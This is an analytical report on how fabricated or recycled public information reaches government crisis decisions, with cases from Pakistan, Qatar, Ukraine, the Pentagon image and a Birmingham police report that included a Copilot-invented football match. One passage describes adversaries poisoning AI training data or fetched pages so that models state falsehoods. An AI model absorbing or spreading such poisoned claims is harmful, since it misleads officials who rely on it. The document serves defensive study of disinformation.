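# How false open-source information could reach government decisions in a crisis, and how to stop it

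## How a public post can become part of a government decision

Governments in a crisis draw on material that anyone can see or buy, such as news reports, social media posts, commercial satellite images and shipping maps. Some of it is false and still reaches the people in charge. On 15 May 2025, days after a short armed conflict between India and Pakistan, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that a British newspaper, The Daily Telegraph, had declared the Pakistan Air Force the "undisputed king of the skies". The newspaper confirmed that its archives hold no such headline, according to Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* (2025). Dar was quoting an image of an invented front page, possibly made with AI.

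Several people had to act, or fail to act, before that page reached the Senate. Someone made it, and someone posted it on 10 May, in a post that drew more than 66,000 views. The next day the prime minister's information coordinator for the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa shared it on Facebook, according to Daily Excelsior's *Pak Foreign Minister Dar Uses 'Fake' News Report Attributed To British Daily* (2025). Some time before the 15th, it reached Dar or someone who helped with his speech. The fact-checkers who exposed the page did not trace that step, so he could have got it from an aide or a colleague, or seen it on his own phone. Geo Fact Check's *Fact-Check* pointed out that the real front page of 10 May was publicly available. Either nobody compared the two, or someone did and was not heard. This is a mild case, because no known decision depended on the page.

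### Terms

*The INT of First Resort*, a strategy from ODNI, the office that oversees the 18 US intelligence organisations, defines open-source intelligence (OSINT) as intelligence that comes entirely from publicly or commercially available information and answers a specific intelligence need. A post is therefore raw material, and becomes OSINT only once somebody has collected it, worked on it and used it to answer a question. In an example from Pangea Research, a small site on research methods, a news article is public information, a commercial satellite image is commercial information, and an assessment of troop movements that checks such images against press reports is OSINT. Most of the checking should happen between the raw item and the finished product, but Dar quoted the raw item.

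Commercially available information is data that anyone can buy, such as satellite images, ship tracks or phone location data. The official US definition, in ODNI's *Commercially Available Information Fact Sheet* (2024), also includes data that companies volunteer for government use alone, but excludes data that a court order compels them to hand over.

An all-source assessment is a written judgement that combines open sources with secret ones such as intercepts, agents and spy satellites. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes such assessments for the prime minister, compares analysis to finding and fitting together the pieces of a jigsaw, and assessment to understanding the whole picture even when some pieces are missing. False public information can do harm at either stage. Analysts may accept it as evidence, or it may lead to a wrong guess about what is missing.

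False material can be fabricated or recycled. Fabricated material is text, images, audio, video or data made or altered to show something that did not happen. Recycled material is genuine footage or images presented as showing a different time or place, such as an explosion from an old war posted as tonight's air strike. Tests for tampering will not flag recycled material because it is unaltered.

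Poisoned information is false material that somebody places in open channels to mislead whoever collects from them, whether or not a government was the target. It may be fabricated or recycled, and it does not have to be a post. Three Cardiff University researchers, Helen Innes, Andrew Dawson and Martin Innes, describe a case involving shipping data in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. On 19 June 2021, the public tracking site MarineTraffic showed two NATO warships leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa at night and coming within miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but webcams in Odesa showed both ships still at their moorings. The site relies on position reports from volunteers and does not verify them.

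Machine-learning researchers use a similar phrase, data poisoning, to mean tampering with the material used to train a model. A model damaged this way can keep giving wrong answers even when everything it later reads is true. Poisoned information is a falsehood given to a person or model that is otherwise sound. The two overlap when an adversary publishes falsehoods for AI systems to absorb. A speaker on a podcast from War Room, a US Army War College publication, said that adversaries are doing well at "polluting specific AI platforms" so that the platforms produce false statements. It is unclear from that remark alone whether the pollution enters during training or through pages that the systems fetch when they answer. The difference matters to a defender because an agency can remove a bad page from its own search results, but not from a model that somebody else has already trained.

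### Four routes to a leader

The intelligence route involves the most people. A collector gathers the item, perhaps by monitoring broadcasts or using software that harvests posts. An open-source unit, such as the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, translates it and examines who published it. An all-source analyst compares it with the secret reporting and writes a judgement, which a briefer takes to the leader. *How the IC Works*, a public guide by the US intelligence agencies, calls material that no one has yet thoroughly examined "raw intelligence" and what the analysts deliver "finished intelligence".

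Anyone on this route can stop a false item, but the open-source unit is best placed to do so. *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* (Pulju, 2024) records a discussion among some two dozen American practitioners, who divided validation into spotting disinformation and judging whether a source is credible and in a position to know what it claims. When agencies buy data, ODNI also requires them to make reasonable efforts to find its original source and how it was produced. In Britain, near the end of this route, senior officials on the Joint Intelligence Committee review and endorse assessments meant for ministers.

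These checks miss what analysts elsewhere in an agency find through their own searches, and one participant in Pulju's discussion complained of the numerous "OSINT amateurs" among those analysts. Another said that the sourcing templates for the president's daily briefing favour a short list of formally issued reports, so analysts and editors tend to cite a few secret sources and leave out the many open ones. If he is right, a judgement can depend on a public post that it doesn't cite, and the next reader can't check that post.

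In 2025, West Midlands Police, a British force, gave false information to a city safety group that was deciding whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match in Birmingham. The force's written report said the club's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham United in November 2023, but no such match took place. One interviewee told Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, that the line came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant (*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, 2026). The chief constable had told both Cooke and Parliament that the force used no AI for the report. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported that he later conceded in a letter to MPs that it had. Cooke also found that some of the report's contents had never gone through the force's intelligence structure,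 and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match, who could have checked them, had no part in preparing the report.

On the news route, a reporter or editor picks up the item, a newspaper or channel runs it, and officials see it in a press summary or on the office television. The government then relies on the newsroom's checking, usually without knowing how much was done. Newsrooms can also add errors. According to the Cardiff researchers, many stories about the false warship tracks blamed a cyberattack or other technical interference because their writers misunderstood how the tracking site gets its data. A forger can also make an item look as if a newsroom has checked it. The invented Telegraph page carried weight because readers assumed that Telegraph editors stood behind it, and Dar presented it to senators as outside support, telling them, "This is not just me saying this."

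In the direct route, which is the shortest, a leader or an aide sees the item on a screen and believes it, and there may be no one to check it. Most of the speakers in Pulju's account thought that policymakers already rely mostly on open-source information. One of them, Sam Gordy of the defence-information firm Janes, said his company sells intelligence directly to several parts of the US Joint Staff, bypassing the staff's own intelligence directorate. Janes does check its sources, rating about 700 people who supply it with information and recording how reliable they have been. A social media post comes with no such record. It also leaves little trace of who read it, which is one reason the last step to Dar is so hard to reconstruct.

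On the foreign route, an ally's service may collect the item and pass it on. The ally then does the checking, and the receiver often sees only the conclusion. *How the IC Works* lists filling information gaps as one benefit of foreign military contacts, but a gap is where the receiver has the least information of its own to compare with the ally's. Even a true statement can change when it is passed on. The West Midlands report said that 5,000 police officers were deployed in Amsterdam during an earlier Maccabi match. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that the 5,000 they had mentioned referred to a different match, in Paris. The figure in the force's own records was about 2,000. Nobody had recorded the call with the Dutch, and the British officer on it had disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so Cooke could not establish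 what the Dutch had said.

An adversary can also pass on a falsehood, but the error is harder to catch when the adversary believes it and acts on it. Suppose Russian commanders had believed the false Sevastopol tracks and sent ships to meet the supposed intruders. Western analysts would have seen real ships moving, and every check they ran would have confirmed the movement, even if the false tracks never appeared in their own reporting. To catch the error, they would have had to ask what the Russians had been reading. Only Russian analysts could have stopped it earlier.

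### What a crisis changes

All four routes are open in quiet times too, but a crisis leaves less time for checking. India struck targets in Pakistan early on 7 May 2025 and the ceasefire came on 10 May, according to Soch Fact Check's *The Daily Telegraph did not publish article praising Pakistan Air Force* (2025). A week-long check begun on the day of the strikes would have ended after the ceasefire. The Birmingham case had a smaller version of this problem. The police made their recommendation before consulting the local Jewish community, partly because the advisory group had moved its meeting forward.

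There is also more to check, and the items can seem to support one another. Alt News' *Pak deputy PM leads nation in praising Air Force* (2025) noted that a fake CNN graphic showing India losing more equipment was spreading at the same time as the Telegraph page. A hurried reader might have thought that two respected foreign outlets agreed.

Meanwhile, people who could check a claim in person tend to leave, as embassies send staff home and reporters move to safer towns. The simplest check is often a witness. Webcams can also help, as they did in exposing the false warship tracks, but they stop working if a port's power is cut. An analyst would then have to wait for a satellite pass or an agent's report.

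The wish to believe is the best documented of these pressures. Alt News observed that the Telegraph page spread amid speculation over which side had suffered the greater losses. The page gave Pakistanis the answer they hoped for. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks, had shaped the police assessment. The errors he lists support this, because careless mistakes ought to fall in both directions and nearly all of these made the visiting supporters look worse. For example, one Dutch officer with hearing loss became several injured officers, and one Maccabi supporter thrown into a canal became Maccabi supporters throwing members of the public into the river.

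### The reach scale

How much a false item matters depends on how far it got toward a government decision. Measuring this on a five-step scale keeps cases comparable. The examples for steps 2 and 5 are hypothetical.

1. Circulated: the invented Telegraph page draws 66,000 views on a single post.
2. Carried by major media: a national television channel shows a faked picture of a burning airbase as real.
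3. Repeated by an official: Dar quotes the Telegraph page in the Senate.
4. Entered an assessment: the match that never took place appears in the police report.
5. Changed an action: a navy sends ships to intercept a voyage that exists only on a tracking site.

An item can skip steps. The West Ham match, for example, never circulated. It went straight from an AI assistant's answer into an assessment, and nobody intended to deceive anyone. Some steps are also easier for an outsider to confirm than others. Anyone can count views or watch a speech, but most assessments are secret, and confirming step 5 requires knowing why somebody acted.

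The Birmingham case shows how easily people claim step 5. Computing's headline blamed the AI error for the decision to ban the supporters, but for the invented match, the dates contradict this. The match appears in a report of 24 October 2025, and Cooke found none of that report's inaccuracies in the spoken briefing of 16 October, after which the group first advised the ban. Other false claims may have had more influence. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), Parliament's Home Affairs Committee counted AI-generated claims among the inaccurate information the force relied on when it judged the supporters unusually dangerous. The committee said the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". Cooke thought that errors already in a letter of 10 October would have been on the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. Step 5 is therefore plausible for those claims, but proving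 it would take evidence that the force would have recommended something else without them.

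## Estimating how much intelligence rests on open sources

The more an assessment relies on public material, the more damage a false public item can do. No government appears to have published a measurement of how much its assessments rely on such material. The percentages in circulation, most of them between 60 and 90, come from people who counted different things or did not say what they were counting.

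### What the percentages count

The two newest estimates come from the roundtable that Pulju recorded, which the CIA hosted in June 2024. Jason Barrett, who coordinated the agencies' open-source work from ODNI, said that open sources could satisfy 60 to 70 percent of US intelligence requirements. A requirement is a question that the government wants its agencies to answer, such as whether a country is moving troops. Brad Ahlskog, head of the open-source centre at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), suggested that the share might be as high as 80 percent.

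Barrett and Ahlskog were estimating how much intelligence open sources could provide. Everyone at the roundtable agreed that the agencies made too little use of these sources, and Randy Nixon, director of the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, said the gap between actual and possible use was growing. This implies that the actual share was lower than either estimate, but it is hard to say how much lower because Pulju records no method behind either number. Both men also had reason to want more money for open-source work, so if their estimates were wrong, they were probably too high.

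Richard, in *Open Source at a Critical Point in History*, quoted Barrett as saying that open sources "can help address" 60 to 70 percent of requirements. Richard was a senior official in the CIA directorate that houses the Open Source Enterprise, and he called the figure a potential that the unit could turn into reality. Helping to address a requirement is much less than satisfying it. If a hundred newspaper articles explain why a government might attack, and one intercept gives the date, the articles helped address the question of when the attack will come, but only the intercept answered it. Anyone who repeats the figure without "can help address" leaves out what it measures.

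The older figures are higher and vaguer. According to Pulju, David Gries wrote in the CIA's journal in 1991 that open sources already provided 80 percent of analysts' information. In 2008 UPI's *U.S. intelligence looks to the Web*, a summary of a USA Today story, put the share at almost 90 percent of the information intelligence officials need and attributed the figure to unnamed officials. Figures as high as 95 percent also circulate, but their origin is unclear.

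These older numbers describe a share of information, which could mean pages read, reports received or facts used. Open sources will make up a large share by almost any measure of volume. Emily Harding, a former Senate intelligence committee official, told the roundtable that the committee's 1,000-page report on Russian election meddling drew on a million pages of open material. A report like that is nearly all open-source when measured by pages of source material, even if its most important finding came from a single intercept.

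Another reason to doubt that the figures are comparable is that Gries wrote before most people had used the web. If his 80 percent and Ahlskog's 80 percent measured the same thing, the web, social media and commercial satellite images would have had no effect on it, which seems unlikely.

The most believable of the old claims are narrower. Pulju's survey of the CIA journal's back issues includes articles by J.J. Bagnall in 1958 and David Moore in 1963, when open sources supplied most of the intelligence on Soviet military doctrine, weapons programmes and the make-up of Soviet forces. That claim is limited to specific subjects, and it has an explanation, since there was little other intelligence on such a closed country. Spy satellites then reduced the dependence on open sources. The share of intelligence that comes from open sources therefore depends on what other sources are available, and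 a single percentage for all subjects and years hides this.

### One week of reporting, four answers

To see how far the counts can diverge, suppose a team of analysts spends a week during a border crisis answering five questions about the country across the border.

| Question | Open sources cited | Secret sources cited | Did open sources help? | Could they have answered it alone? | Would the judgement change without them? |
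|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the army moved toward the border? | 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the public want a war? | 9 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did a strike hit the airbase? | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has the government offered talks? | 4 | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are its nuclear forces on alert? | 0 | 4 | No | No | No |
| Total | 20 of 30 (67%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

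The head of this team could truthfully say that its work was 80, 67, 60 or 40 percent open-source. The 80 percent figure matches Richard's wording, and the 60 percent figure matches Pulju's.

The last column matters most for the risk of false material. Suppose someone fakes a video of tanks near the border. The team also has spy satellite pictures showing where the tanks really are, so the fake wastes only an afternoon of the team's time. But the judgement that a strike hit the airbase rests on one video of a fire and one intercept in which a pilot mentions an explosion without saying where. If that video is fake, the team has no evidence that the explosion was at the base. The video is one of thirty citations, so a count of citations would give it a weight of about 3 percent, but it might matter more than the other 29 to a leader deciding whether to retaliate.

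Even the last column is crude. It has a "yes" for both public opinion and the airbase, although one false item would change the judgement on the airbase and nine sources support the judgement on public opinion. If those nine are independent, meaning that none of them took its report from another, a forger would have to fake several to change that judgement. It would therefore help to count, for each judgement that depends on open sources, how many items would have to be false before the judgement changed.

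Removing open sources also tests only how much a judgement depends on the open material already in the file. The judgement on nuclear forces uses none, so it passes, but a convincing fake video of missile launchers leaving their base could still lead the team to abandon a correct "no". To measure its exposure, an agency would have to remove the open material from some files and add false material to others.

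Open sources also influence intelligence in ways that are never cited. One aim of the US open-source strategy, as Pulju summarises it, is to support other kinds of intelligence collection. A post about an airfield, for example, may lead someone to point a satellite at it. If the post is false, the imagery shows an empty runway and the written judgement is still correct, but nobody was watching the right airfield.

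No agency seems to have published a count like the one in the last column, though producing one would not be hard. Two teams could work from the same week's file, one of them without the open sources, and someone else could compare their judgements. Counting citations in finished reports would be easier but misleading because, according to a complaint at the roundtable, briefing templates favour secret reports.

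Any count would also need an agreed definition of open source. Nobody at the roundtable distinguished OSINT from other unclassified work, such as an analyst's own internet search or the purchase of data. Favere (2024), who had spent 15 years in the CIA's open-source units, wrote in *Debating Open Source* that most people in the agencies do not know the basic terms. She quotes an advocate who has repeatedly heard veterans ask in meetings what open source is. A survey asking such people how much they rely on it would be of little use.

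### Signs of actual use

No measurement is available, but there are some direct signs that open sources reach the top of government. The President's Daily Brief is the secret summary that US agencies prepare for the president each day. UPI reported in 2008 that some of its contents came from public internet sources, and that analysts had used such sources to compile evidence on Iran's nuclear programme. In *An Argument for Open Source Intelligence Secrecy*, Aftergood (2008) agreed that some open-source products had reportedly appeared in the brief, but thought few of them offered insights sensitive enough for disclosure to do harm. He also pointed out that the agencies withhold most of their open-source products from the public. This is one reason outsiders cannot measure the use of open sources themselves. Both accounts are 18 years old, and neither gives the share of intelligence that comes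 from open sources.

The best evidence for heavy reliance on open sources concerns the first hours of an event. Richard wrote that the Open Source Enterprise's reporting on unrest, coups, conflicts and humanitarian disasters often gives the earliest warning and the most detail. Harding similarly credited the social media platform X with early detection of events from natural disasters to the US raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Richard was writing about his own directorate and did not say how often an early report turned out to be false. But the claim is plausible, since a bystander with a phone can post within a minute, while a satellite has to pass overhead and an agent has to find a safe way to report.

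How much an agency depends on open sources during a crisis matters more than its yearly average. In the first hour of a coup, it may have only open sources, so nearly every judgement about the coup would change without them. An agency that depends on open sources for 40 percent of its judgements over a year could depend on them for all of its judgements in that hour, when it has also had the least time to check them.

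The US strategy for 2024 to 2026 calls OSINT the "INT of first resort", but that is still an aim. ("INT" is the agencies' shorthand for a type of intelligence, as in SIGINT for intercepted signals.) The roundtable's participants agreed that the agencies' culture would have to change a great deal to achieve this aim. One of them said that most all-source analysts gravitate to agents' reports and intercepts, and lack the languages and expertise to make full use of open sources. Favere cites a RAND study which found that agencies often treat public information as a separate stream, when it could be a foundation for all their analysis.

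In CSIS's *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, Harding says new analysts learn the rule "don't chase CNN", because there is no point in repeating more slowly what the press has already reported. She blames the rule for the low value that agencies have put on open information. The rule may also let false reports reach leaders unchecked. If analysts leave a story alone because it is already on television, the agency appears to rely little on open sources, but the leader has still seen the story and nobody has checked it.

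Reliance on open sources may also vary with how long a leader has been in office. Nixon said that new administrations tend to want secret intelligence, which George W. Bush called the "good stuff", and that this preference fades as officials learn when they need secrets.

### Print, broadcast and purchased data

Nixon complained that many people at the roundtable used "OSINT" to mean social media, or at most digital material. Much publicly available information, often the most useful, is still in print, on television and on the radio. He suspected that colleagues took this material for granted because his unit and its predecessor had supplied it free since 1941. It isn't free to produce, because someone has to record, translate and interpret it.

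Reading open sources well is a specialised skill. China abolished insignia on its army's uniforms during the Cultural Revolution, but analysts could still identify officers by counting their pockets, Gail Solin wrote in the CIA's journal in 1975. She and Herman Croom, who wrote in 1969, both stressed that seeing through a country's propaganda requires deep knowledge of that country.

A defence built around social media would miss much of this. Software that looks for fake accounts or altered images would not catch a radio bulletin falsely announcing that a general has resigned. To doubt the bulletin, somebody has to know that the station has never announced a military appointment, or that its usual newsreader was replaced the night before.

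Purchased data is another large part of open-source intelligence. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, is also the main buyer of commercial satellite images for the intelligence agencies and the military. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee said it had long worried about low funding for these images, and that a mismatch between what the office buys and what the mapping agency needs had contributed to shortfalls. A satellite image of an undamaged airbase is one of the quickest ways to rebut a video that shows it burning, and buying fewer images would leave analysts with fewer ways to test such claims.

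### Money

Barrett called the years from 2010 to 2020 a "lost decade" for open-source budgets, and Nixon said the budgets had been falling while the amount of information grew rapidly. Both acknowledged that other spending on open sources may be budgeted under other names, such as publications or data, so total spending might have risen even as the money labelled open-source fell. Still, Nixon and Ahlskog said they could not afford all the commercial data their colleagues wanted.

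Analysts don't necessarily rely less on open sources when the budget shrinks. They still have web browsers, and OSIRIS, an AI tool from the Open Source Enterprise, has summarised open material for them since 2023. But a smaller budget leaves fewer specialists to examine an item before others use it. Reliance could stay level or rise while checking declines, which is the combination most likely to let false material through.

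Outsiders cannot tell from the budget how much is spent on open-source intelligence. The administration asked for $81.9 billion for the national intelligence programme in fiscal year 2027, according to the Senate committee, but the breakdown is secret apart from some limited unclassified sums. The House Intelligence Committee tried to give Congress a clearer view of open-source spending. Its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) had a whole title on open-source intelligence, with sections on budget materials, common training standards and audits of spending on public and commercial information. That title might have produced a spending figure, if only for Congress, but the version that passed as part of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) does not include it.

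### US organisation after the 2026 cuts

Until 2026 the arrangement for managing open-source work was complicated but known. The CIA's director managed it for all the agencies and delegated daily management to the head of the Open Source Enterprise, who also chaired a committee with members from every agency. DIA managed it for the military. The OSINT executive at ODNI, Barrett's post, coordinated the rest, though Harding noted that the executive had limited power to compel anyone. She traced this to a compromise at ODNI's creation in 2004, when each agency already had its own small open-source effort and its own customers.

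The office above that post, ODNI, then shrank. Tulsi Gabbard stepped down as director of national intelligence in June 2026, and President Trump installed Bill Pulte as acting director. That month ODNI dismissed six people and returned 45 to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. A source told CBS that these people had no tasks or outdated ones. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* that the cuts soon reached a senior official in a key coordinating role. By late July Pulte had announced a 30 percent staff reduction, and a fifth round of dismissals was under way, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*.

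Jay Clayton took over in August. Palmer (2026), summarising a New York Times report in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, writes that Clayton wants to return the office to its traditional functions, including coordination among the 18 agencies. Clayton has also dismissed and reassigned officials.

It is unclear whether the post of OSINT executive survived these changes. The CIA and DIA employ the people who do most of the collecting and translating, so cuts at ODNI may not have affected them. The cuts do put the agencies' joint work at risk. The 2024 strategy, which runs only to the end of 2026, promised a central catalogue of open-source data for all the agencies, with common labels, under ODNI's overall direction. Harding admits that such a catalogue is dull and expensive, but it would give an agency that found a corrupted set of ship tracks one place to warn the other 17.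 Without it, each agency might have to discover the problem separately.

The Senate committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would end the legal requirement for the agencies' chief data officer and ODNI's foreign languages programme. Both concern skills that open-source work needs. The committee approved the bill 14 to 3 in May 2026, but it had not become law when the committee published its report in August.

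The CIA could also come to depend more on open sources if allies share less intelligence with it. Tim Weiner, who has covered US intelligence for decades, said in KWBU's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) that the CIA needs help from the British, Dutch and Saudi services, among others, and that this help is much harder to get than it was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Weiner is a harsh critic of the administration, and his claim is hard to verify from outside. If he is right, the CIA has fewer secret reports to check public claims against, so more of its judgements would change if the open sources were wrong, even without using open sources more than before.

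### Other states

Favere notes that the American monitoring service of 1941 copied BBC Monitoring, the BBC's service for following foreign media. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation does not seem to have published what share of its judgements depends on open sources.

Claims that China invests heavily in open-source intelligence come with few details. According to Favere, American advocates of open-source work often cite press reports about China's spending on it. At the roundtable, William Usher and Kristin Wood, both former CIA officials, said that China, Russia and other adversaries were investing heavily and that the United States was "getting crushed". Pulju records no budget or headcount from them. Each was also arguing for a new American open-source organisation, and a rival's lead helps make that case.

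The evidence on China is more specific. The same issue of the CIA's journal carried an article by Jonah Victor on shrinking access to information inside the country, which Pulju took as a reason to doubt that open sources will keep growing. As sources disappear, analysts rely more on each one that remains, and a government that decides which ones remain has some control over what foreigners conclude.

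There is even less public evidence on India and Israel, and there appears to be no official estimate for either. Saying that either government is more or less exposed than the US government would be a guess.

If Usher and Wood are right about China and Russia, the investment carries a risk they did not mention. A service that collects more public material also takes in more false material, unless its checking grows at the same rate. It would then be more likely to act on a falsehood, as in the imagined Russian response to the Sevastopol tracks.

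## Cases from 2016 to 2023 in which false public reports moved officials or markets

Reporters and researchers have traced four falsehoods from these years in some detail. One prompted a defence minister to issue a nuclear warning, one came shortly before a blockade, one coincided with a brief fall in share prices, and one failed within hours.

### Pakistan's nuclear warning to Israel, December 2016

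On 20 December 2016, a website called AWDnews published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria, according to a New York Times report carried by NDTV. Three days later, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, wrote on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry replied publicly the next day that the story was "entirely false", RFE/RL reported.

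Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) pointed out that the false story contradicted itself. The headline attributed the statement to Israel's defence minister, while the first paragraph attributed it to a former one, Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the post in May. An aide who followed Israeli politics might have noticed, but a senior Pakistani foreign ministry official complained that Asif did not seem to have consulted anyone, according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*. The story took the direct route, in which a leader sees false information on a screen himself.

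AWDnews had only around 12,000 visitors a month, according to Reuters' *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world*, but its story reached step 3 of the reach scale, repetition by an official. Software that alerts analysts to fast-spreading posts would probably have missed the story until the minister spread it. Reuters found that AWDnews belonged to a network of more than 70 sites with links to Iran, but could not determine whether the Iranian government was behind them. Asif learned of the Iranian link only when Reuters contacted him, two years after his tweet.

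There is no sign that Pakistan did anything with its nuclear forces. But a foreign analyst who checked the tweet would have found that the warning was genuine. The same would be true of the imagined Russian response to the Sevastopol tracks.

### The planted statements in Qatar, May 2017

Early on 24 May 2017, the website of the state-run Qatar News Agency reported that the country's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, had called Iran an "Islamic power" and praised Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, at a military ceremony. Both positions would have angered Qatar's neighbours. Qatar said that hackers had planted the remarks. The interior ministry said in its *Ministry of the Interior Statement on Piracy Crime on Qatar News Agency* (2017) that the hackers had installed a file in April, which they later used to publish the report at 12:13 a.m.

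Qatar says it sent out alerts within 45 minutes, but Saudi government outlets kept broadcasting the remarks, according to The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a reprinted Washington Post report. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt cited the remarks and immediately banned Qatari media. Twelve days after the hack, they began a blockade, cutting relations and closing their borders to traffic with Qatar.

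The remarks were on the agency's own website, so checking the original source, normally the best way to verify a quotation, would have made them look genuine. Asking someone who had been at the ceremony was a better check.

Anonymous US intelligence officials told the Post that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan on 23 May. The officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to do it. The UAE called the report false and denied any role. Earlier reports had blamed Russian hackers, which Russia denied. Both accounts could be true if the UAE hired Russian hackers.

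### Cause or pretext

Good Authority's *A plague of Twitter bots is roiling the Middle East* called the hack the first recorded cyberattack to provoke a protracted international crisis. But in *Can Fake News Lead to War?*, written a week into the blockade, Ünver (2017) thought that the intention to escalate already existed and that the false material may or may not have affected the decision.

One can choose between these views by asking whether the action would have happened without the item. If it would have, the item was at most a pretext. Jones (2019), in *Propaganda, Fake News, and Fake Trends*, borrows a distinction between an orchestrated pretext, which a government creates as an excuse for aggression, and a pretext of convenience, which it seizes on to push through a policy it has already prepared.

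There is some evidence for Jones's conclusion that somebody had prepared a propaganda campaign in advance. He found that a hashtag calling Qatar "the bankroller of terror" was trending on Twitter three days before the news of the remarks broke. He also found 234 automated accounts, created in April, whose profiles attacked Qatar's government and ruling family. The hashtag is the firmer evidence, because Jones collected the accounts on 28 May and their owners could have rewritten the profiles after the hack. Even if somebody did prepare a propaganda campaign, that doesn't show that anyone had planned the blockade.

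A more direct claim surfaced in 2019, when a congressional committee interviewed Rex Tillerson, who was US secretary of state during the crisis. The committee's lawyer told him that the rulers of Saudi Arabia and the UAE had apparently described their blockade plans to two of President Trump's advisers, Jared Kushner and Steve Bannon, at a private dinner on about 20 May 2017. emptywheel's *Amid Description of Kushner's Shadow Foreign Policy, Tillerson Counters a Jared Claim* (2019) quotes the exchange. If the dinner took place, the plans were older than the planted remarks. But Tillerson had never heard of it, the committee cited no source, and the White House said it never happened, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. Axios' *Rex Tillerson says Jared Kushner repeatedly circumvented State Department* (2019) nevertheless omitted the lawyer's "apparently"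 and described the dinner as a fact.

The remarks are not among the official reasons for the blockade. The Saudi announcement, printed in full in The National's *Saudi Arabia statement on severing Qatar ties*, lists grievances going back to 1995. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE supports statements of Kingdom of Bahrain and Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2017) cites support for terrorist groups and a broken 2014 agreement on returning Gulf diplomats to Doha. That agreement implies the neighbours had already withdrawn diplomats three years before the planted remarks.

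Qatar's neighbours had good reason not to mention the remarks, because Qatar had been calling them fake for twelve days. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The UAE also accused Qatar of violating a summit statement of 21 May that dealt partly with Iran. The emir's supposed praise of Iran is an obvious candidate for the violation, since the accusation came only two weeks after the statement.

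The blockade continued after Qatar's denial, and the four governments' later demands, such as closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera, did not depend on what the emir had said. This too suggests a pretext, though some people may have sincerely disbelieved the denial. Jones notes that many analysts outside Qatar thought a hack unlikely, because claiming to have been hacked is a common excuse.

The remarks were probably a pretext for the blockade, though they may have affected its timing or made it easier to justify at home. The evidence that they changed an action (step 5) is stronger for the media ban, which came immediately and cited them. Even if they did change an action, not all four governments were necessarily deceived. If the UAE ordered the hack, it knew the remarks were false. It is not known whether the other three believed them.

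Analysts working for a country outside the dispute who correctly judged the remarks to be fake and then discarded them would have missed a warning. Saudi outlets kept repeating the remarks after the denial, which was a sign of what was coming. An assessment should leave out the false claim but report that a government is promoting it.

### The surrender video, March 2022

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put false messages on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), the messages said that President Volodymyr Zelensky had fled Kyiv and urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons. The same day, hackers posted a deepfake (an AI-made video imitating a real person) on a Ukrainian news website. In it, Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The messages and the video also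 spread on Telegram and on VKontakte, a Russian social network.

The channel confirmed the hack, and Zelensky filmed a reply that day. The video reached only step 1, circulation. A real broadcaster carried the ticker messages, but this does not count as step 2 because its editors had not accepted them as true. There is no sign that any Ukrainian unit surrendered because of the falsehood.

Michigan Public (2022) reported that Ukrainian officials had been warning of such videos for weeks. The warnings probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, told Fortune (2022) that the deepfake of Zelensky "wasn't convincing, and he could reply fast". It would probably have failed even without the warnings. They would have mattered more if the fake had been good and Zelensky had been out of contact.

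### The Pentagon picture, May 2023

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts, some of them verified, shared a fake picture of smoke beside a building they said was the Pentagon. News outlets outside the United States, including the Russian state-backed channel RT, repeated the claim, according to an Associated Press fact-check in the Dumas Clarion. The Dow Jones fell about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 and had recovered by 10:13. The broader S&P 500 went from a gain of 0.02 percent to a loss of 0.15 percent and was positive again by 10:11. These market figures are from *Verified Twitter accounts share fake image of explosion near Pentagon causing confusion* (2023), a CNN report published by NBC Palm Springs.

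The fire department of Arlington, the county where the Pentagon stands, denied the explosion in a tweet just before 10:30, according to Kertscher of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It also issued a joint denial with the Pentagon's police force (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023). Prices had recovered about a quarter of an hour before the tweet, although news reports often credit the quick denial with calming the market. The denial more likely stopped newsrooms and officials from repeating the claim later that morning. Traders may simply have noticed that the building in the image does not look much like the Pentagon.

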